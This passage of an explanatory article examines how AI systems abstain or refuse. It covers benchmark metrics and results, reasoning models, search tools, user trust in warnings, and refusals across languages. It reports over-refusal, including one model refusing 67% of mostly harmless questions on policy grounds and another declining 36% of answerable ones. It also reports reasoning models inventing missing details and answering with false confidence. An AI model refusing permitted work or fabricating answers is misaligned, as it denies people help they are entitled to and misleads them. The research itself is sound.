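If the search failed, the assistant should still not present the old advice as current. It could reply: "I couldn't check the current advice. The starting age was 50 for years, but in 2023 the Task Force proposed lowering it to 40. Its website or your doctor can confirm whether that happened." This reply is useful only if the model can recall the 2023 proposal, so the developer should test the fallback too. If the model can't recall it, the assistant should decline to answer and direct her to the same two sources.

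## Do these warnings and refusals make answers more reliable?

A system that abstains more will usually make fewer mistakes, but it will also withhold some correct answers. Testers have to count both effects and find out whether people pay attention to the warnings.

### Why one number can mislead

Four measures capture most of what a system gains and loses by abstaining:

- Attempt rate: the share of all questions that the model answers.
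- Accuracy when answering: the share of those answers that are right.
- Productive abstention: the share of unanswerable questions that the model declines.
- Over-abstention: the share of answerable questions that it declines but could have answered correctly.

A program that declined to answer anything would make no mistakes and score 100% for productive abstention. Only its attempt rate of zero would show that it was useless.

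Real leaderboards can have a milder version of this problem. In one edition of Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience, at 1%. Declining to answer lowers this rate, and a model with about a billion parameters can't know many obscure facts, so it most likely declined nearly every question. A strong model can also have a low rate. Artificial Analysis reports 11% on version 1.1 of the test for Gemini 4 Carbon, which had the highest net score in November 2026.

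A low attempt rate isn't always a fault. GPT-4o refused 99% of LLMLagBench's questions about events after its last break, and it probably had little chance of getting them right.

### Counting right answers and right abstentions together

Know2Guess, the benchmark from Meng and colleagues, gives credit for both. Its 1,200 questions are divided into four zones. The first three cover well-known facts, less well-known facts, and questions with distracting or indirect wording. Together they hold 960 answerable questions, taken from public question sets on subjects such as trivia, science and medicine. The fourth zone has 240 unanswerable questions, which a program built from invented names, unsupported combinations of details, or descriptions that leave out something essential. One asks who received the "Valewick Medal" in 2019.

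The researchers tested nine open models, with up to 24 billion parameters, on 1,080 of the questions. The main score adds right answers to right abstentions and divides by the number of questions. The best model, Qwen3.5-9B, answered 419 questions correctly and declined 197 of the 213 unanswerable ones:

(419 + 197) / 1,080 = 0.57

These are the results for four of the models, with some counts calculated from the published rates:

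| Model | Right answers | Right abstentions | Answerable questions declined | Wrong answers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 419 | 197 | 49 | 415 | 0.57 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 383 | 200 | 31 | 466 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-8B | 297 | 213 | 312 | 258 | 0.47 |
| Llama-3-8B | 359 | 24 | 1 | 695 | 0.35 |
| Declining everything | 0 | 213 | 867 | 0 | 0.20 |

Three of the nine models scored lower than a program that declined everything. One of them, Qwen2.5-1.5B, refused 67% of the questions on policy grounds, though many were harmless. Meng and colleagues gave no credit for these refusals.

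Qwen3-8B declined every unanswerable question, but it also declined 36% of the answerable ones, or 312 questions. Meng and colleagues call this unnecessary abstention, but the term overstates the harm because the model would have got some of those questions wrong. If it would have answered a quarter of the 312 correctly, for example, then declining them lost 78 right answers and prevented 234 wrong ones. A tester could find the real figures by asking the same questions again and requiring an answer.

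Prompt wording also made a large difference. With a shorter prompt, Llama-3-8B's correct abstentions rose from 24 to 155 while its correct answers fell only from 359 to 325, and its score rose by 0.09, to 0.44. Scores varied by 0.16 across all the prompts, but that range includes a prompt that asked for a best guess and offered no way to abstain. Developers should therefore test a model with the prompt their product will use.

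The models' stated confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. For the five highest-scoring models, it differed from the share of right answers by 42 to 57 percentage points on average, so showing users these confidence figures would badly mislead them.

Some of the abstentions may have been reactions to the style of the questions. Meng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the words and letter sequences in 120 practice questions. Given one answerable and one unanswerable question from the test, it would pick out the unanswerable one 98% of the time, partly from words such as "observatory" and "festival". When it classified questions individually at its default setting, however, it identified only 46% of the unanswerable ones.

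This is a good reason not to treat a high score for productive abstention as proof of self-knowledge. But the classifier, unlike the models, had learned from labelled examples of this benchmark. Some of the clues are also legitimate, since an unfamiliar name is a sensible reason to abstain. A fairer test would use pairs of questions with almost the same wording, where only one has an answer.

### Does reasoning make models worse at abstaining?

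Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer. In AbstentionBench, this made them worse at noticing missing information.

Kirichenko and colleagues assembled 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions and tested 20 models from 2024 and early 2025. They created some of the questions by deleting the background from mathematics and science problems, leaving only the final question. A small Llama model judged whether each response abstained, and was right 88% of the time on a sample that people had marked.

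Models abstained nearly perfectly on one dataset of questions with unknown answers but almost never on MediQ, which asks about patients without giving all the relevant details. Increasing the size of Llama 3.1 from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters made almost no difference to its abstention.

The researchers then compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. They often expressed doubt in their reasoning but still gave a definite answer, sometimes after inventing the missing information. This is probably because developers train such models on problems that always have an answer and reward them for finding it. However, two pairs of models are too few to establish a general rule, and results were mixed when the researchers varied the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1.

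Newer studies mostly agree, with some complications. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning and ordinary versions of open models from six families. The ordinary versions were better at abstaining than at answering, and the reasoning versions were worse at abstaining. But the study mainly compared the gap between the two skills, which can widen just because a model gets better at answering.

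They also tested people on 24 of the questions. The 83 participants who passed an attention check recognised when to abstain better than any of the reasoning models did. The comparison favours people somewhat, because they saw examples first and then chose between "Answerable" and "Not definitively answerable", while the models had to write a full response. However, the models did get a prompt warning them that information might be missing.

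Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* that the effect of reasoning training on abstention can depend on the prompt. They gave the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model standard reasoning training and tested it on AbstentionBench. The share of unanswerable questions the model declined to answer fell from 59.5% to 49.9% after training when the prompt invited abstention, but rose from 38.7% to 45.2% with a normal prompt. They started with a base model without assistant training, so this doesn't directly contradict the comparison by Kirichenko and colleagues.

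*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested six frontier models on 6,069 robot instructions, each paired with an image. On average, the models abstained 41.3% of the time when the object in the instruction was missing, but only 2.6% of the time when the instruction could refer to more than one object. GPT-5.4 abstained less as its reasoning effort rose.

Different rewards can prevent much of this harm. Ordinary reasoning training rewards only success, so it encourages guessing just as right-or-wrong grading does. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, first tried adding a smaller reward, c, for a safe fallback such as abstaining. In a maze test with a small network, every value of c from 0.3 upwards led the network to choose the fallback every time. They then trained models to maximise

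(1 − c) × ln P(success) + c × ln(1 − P(error))

The first term falls without limit as the chance of success approaches zero, which discourages a model from always abstaining. The second term penalises errors, and a larger c gives it more weight.

On AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, the most cautious version gave wrong answers 8.9% of the time, compared with 79.1% after ordinary training. Its share of right answers was only 3.1 percentage points lower. The model with ordinary training can't have got more than 20.9% right, so the cautious one must have declined at least 73% of the problems. Losing so few right answers to avoid so many wrong ones is well worth it for someone who would otherwise have to check every solution. The result may not carry over to factual questions, because a calculation that is going badly can show signs of error that a wrongly remembered date may not.

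### What do frontier models gain by declining?

Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, had language models write 194 questions about findings in Arctic research papers, each with four possible answers and an option to abstain. Each question had two versions, one that included the right answer and one that replaced it with a fourth wrong answer. Eight recent commercial models answered each version three times with high reasoning effort.

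The first four columns below apply when the right answer was on the list. The shares of right and wrong answers are approximate because they come from combining several published figures.

| Model | Declined | Right | Wrong | Right when answering | Declined after the right answer was removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63% | 34% | 3% | 92% | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 31% | 21% | 59% | 51% |
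| Claude Opus 5 | 41% | 40% | 19% | 68% | 48% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36% | 45% | 19% | 70% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6% | 56% | 38% | 59% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 58% | 42% | 58% | 2% |

Astra's caution made its answers much more reliable. It gave about 24 fewer right answers per 100 questions than GPT-5.6 Sol, but about 39 fewer wrong ones. Under the threshold rule, Astra is the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about 0.6 times as much harm as a right answer does good. Declining many questions is not enough to make answers more reliable. Sonnet 5 declined about half of the questions, yet its answers were no more accurate than those of Gemini 3.8 Flash, which declined few.

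Removing the right answer from the options increased abstention surprisingly little. Astra had chosen the right answer 34% of the time when it was available, but its abstention rate rose by only 11 percentage points when it was removed. If its other responses stayed the same, Astra abstained on about a third of the questions it would have answered correctly and chose a wrong option on the rest. Fable 5.1 had a similar increase. The changes for the other six models were not statistically significant after correcting for testing eight models.

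These models probably decline mainly because they are unsure about a question as a whole, and they often fail to reject a list of wrong options. Some may treat a multiple-choice question as a request for the closest answer. No Arctic scientist checked the questions, so some of the "wrong" options may be defensible. All eight models used high reasoning effort, but their abstention rates ranged from 0% to 63%. This complicates the findings on reasoning, because how a developer trains a model seems to matter more than whether it reasons.

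Developers' own reports are hard to compare because they use other tests. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online version of part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports the model's results on the company's private set of difficult factual questions. Without search, 60.1% of its answers were right and 12.9% were unsure, which leaves 27% wrong. It was right much more often than Claude Opus 4.6, which got 41% right, but it was still wrong about twice as often as it was unsure. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.7 reports that the model pushed back on false premises 77.2% of the time.

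Such figures are useful for comparing models from one developer on one test. They would be more useful if developers also reported how many of the declined questions the model could have answered correctly.

### When does searching help?

Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, tested nine models with and without a Wikipedia search tool. Half of the 1,188 questions had answers, and the other half, matched for length and subject, had false premises, unknown answers or missing context.

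Search raised average accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%. The researchers also report that it reduced correct abstention on the unanswerable ones from 54.7% to 47.7%, a relative fall of 12.8%. Most of that fall came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight fell by only about 2.5 percentage points on average, while their accuracy on answerable questions rose by about 12.6. For most of these models, search helped far more than it harmed. The language model that marked the responses agreed with people 84% of the time, so a difference of 2.5 points is rather uncertain.

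Models abstained least often when a question lacked context. One such question asks for the capital of Georgia, which could mean the country or the American state. Replying "Tbilisi for the country, Atlanta for the state" would help most users more than declining would. A low abstention score on such a question therefore isn't necessarily a problem, but it is a serious one when a medical question leaves out the patient's symptoms.

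Whether a model abstains also depends on the documents its search finds. On unanswerable questions, models abstained 89–99% of the time when all the relevant documents indicated that the question had no answer, but only 16–20% of the time when all of them seemed to support an answer. Documents indicating that a question had no answer made up only 13–22% of what the models retrieved for these questions, since people seldom write pages to say that something is unknown.

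The researchers measured cost in units based on typical prices:

cost = tokens written + 0.25 × tokens read + 500 × searches

A response with 200 tokens written, 2,000 read and one search would count as 200 + 500 + 500 = 1,200 units. The cost per success is the total number of units divided by the number of correct responses, including correct abstentions. With search, it doubled on average, from 382 to 765 units. For o4-mini, the first search brought most of the gain in accuracy, and searches after about the seventh added nothing. OpenAI's o4-mini-deep-research, which searches much more, used about 38,900 units per success.

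When Xie and colleagues told six models they could abstain if a question had no answer, correct abstention rose from 50.2% to 60.2%, and the cost per success fell by about a quarter. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by 1.5 points. A knowledge map could reduce the cost further by preventing searches for facts the model already knows reliably and for questions that no source can settle, but Xie and colleagues did not test one.

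### Do people act on warnings?

A warning improves decisions only if people trust doubtful answers less without losing confidence in good ones. In 2024, Sunnie Kim and colleagues tested this by asking 404 people medical questions and giving some of these people help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers included phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with the system less often and gave more accurate answers themselves, though they still followed some of its wrong answers. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects, which could have been due to chance.

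Sources can help too. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports an online experiment with 308 people in which explanations made them rely more on both right and wrong answers. They relied less on wrong answers when the system gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. But few people may check those sources. Participants clicked on them 63.8% of the time in a small study where they thought aloud, but only 25.8% of the time in the online experiment. The system in the experiment was right half the time, so people may be even less inclined to check a current model that is usually right.

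Research on computer warnings suggests that people ignore a disclaimer that appears under every answer, though there is less direct evidence for this. In 2018, Anthony Vance and colleagues published a three-week field experiment with warnings about the permissions that mobile apps request. People heeded the warnings less and less, but the decline was much slower when their appearance kept changing. A chatbot's disclaimer is even easier to ignore, because users don't have to click on anything to continue.

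A direct test could adapt the design of *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026). Its participants answered eight questions with prepared AI responses and could follow links or search the web. Some responses had no uncertainty marks, while others had them on individual words, reasoning steps or the whole response. Researchers could add a group that saw the same disclaimer every time, then compare how often each group checked answers that were wrong. Eight questions might be too few for people to get used to a disclaimer, so the test should run over several weeks.

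### Who gets the refusals?

Models tend to know less about smaller countries and smaller languages, such as Tok Pisin. If they decline to answer when their confidence is low, they will refuse more questions from people who live in those countries or speak those languages. In TiEBe, for example, Qwen2-72B lost accuracy outside English mainly because it refused more often.

The obvious reply is that a confident false answer would harm Tok Pisin speakers more than a refusal. Suppose 100 people ask questions in each language, and compare a system that answers everything with one that abstains when it has low confidence. These figures are invented:

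| | English | Tok Pisin |
|---|---|---|
| Answering everything | 85 right, 15 wrong | 50 right, 50 wrong |
| Abstaining at low confidence | 82 right, 8 wrong, 10 declined | 37 right, 8 wrong, 55 declined |

For Tok Pisin speakers, the rule withholds 13 right answers and prevents 42 wrong ones. It benefits them if a wrong answer does more than about 0.3 times as much harm as a right answer does good. For English speakers, the threshold is about 0.4. The rule is therefore slightly easier to justify for Tok Pisin speakers, although they get far more refusals.

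The conclusion could change if the system's confidence scores are less accurate in Tok Pisin. A tester could ask the declined questions again, require answers, and have fluent speakers mark them. If many more of these answers are right in Tok Pisin than in English, the system is too cautious with Tok Pisin speakers, and the developer should recalibrate it for that language.

The harm also depends on what people do after a refusal or a wrong answer. An English speaker who gets a refusal can usually find the answer elsewhere, but a Tok Pisin speaker may have no other written source. Having fewer sources to check also makes a wrong answer harder to catch. Researchers would have to follow users after both kinds of response to learn whether they asked someone else, went without an answer or acted on a false one. The result would probably differ between a question about a football match and one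 about a medicine dose.

Even if refusals are better than false answers, they can let a developer neglect the underlying gap in the data, because polite refusals may not attract the complaints and bad publicity that a high error rate does. Developers should therefore publish how often their models attempt an answer in each language and region, alongside accuracy figures, and prioritize better data where those rates are lowest. In the meantime, a system could search in other languages and translate what it finds, which would help with questions about medicines and world news but much less with those about a village's land records.
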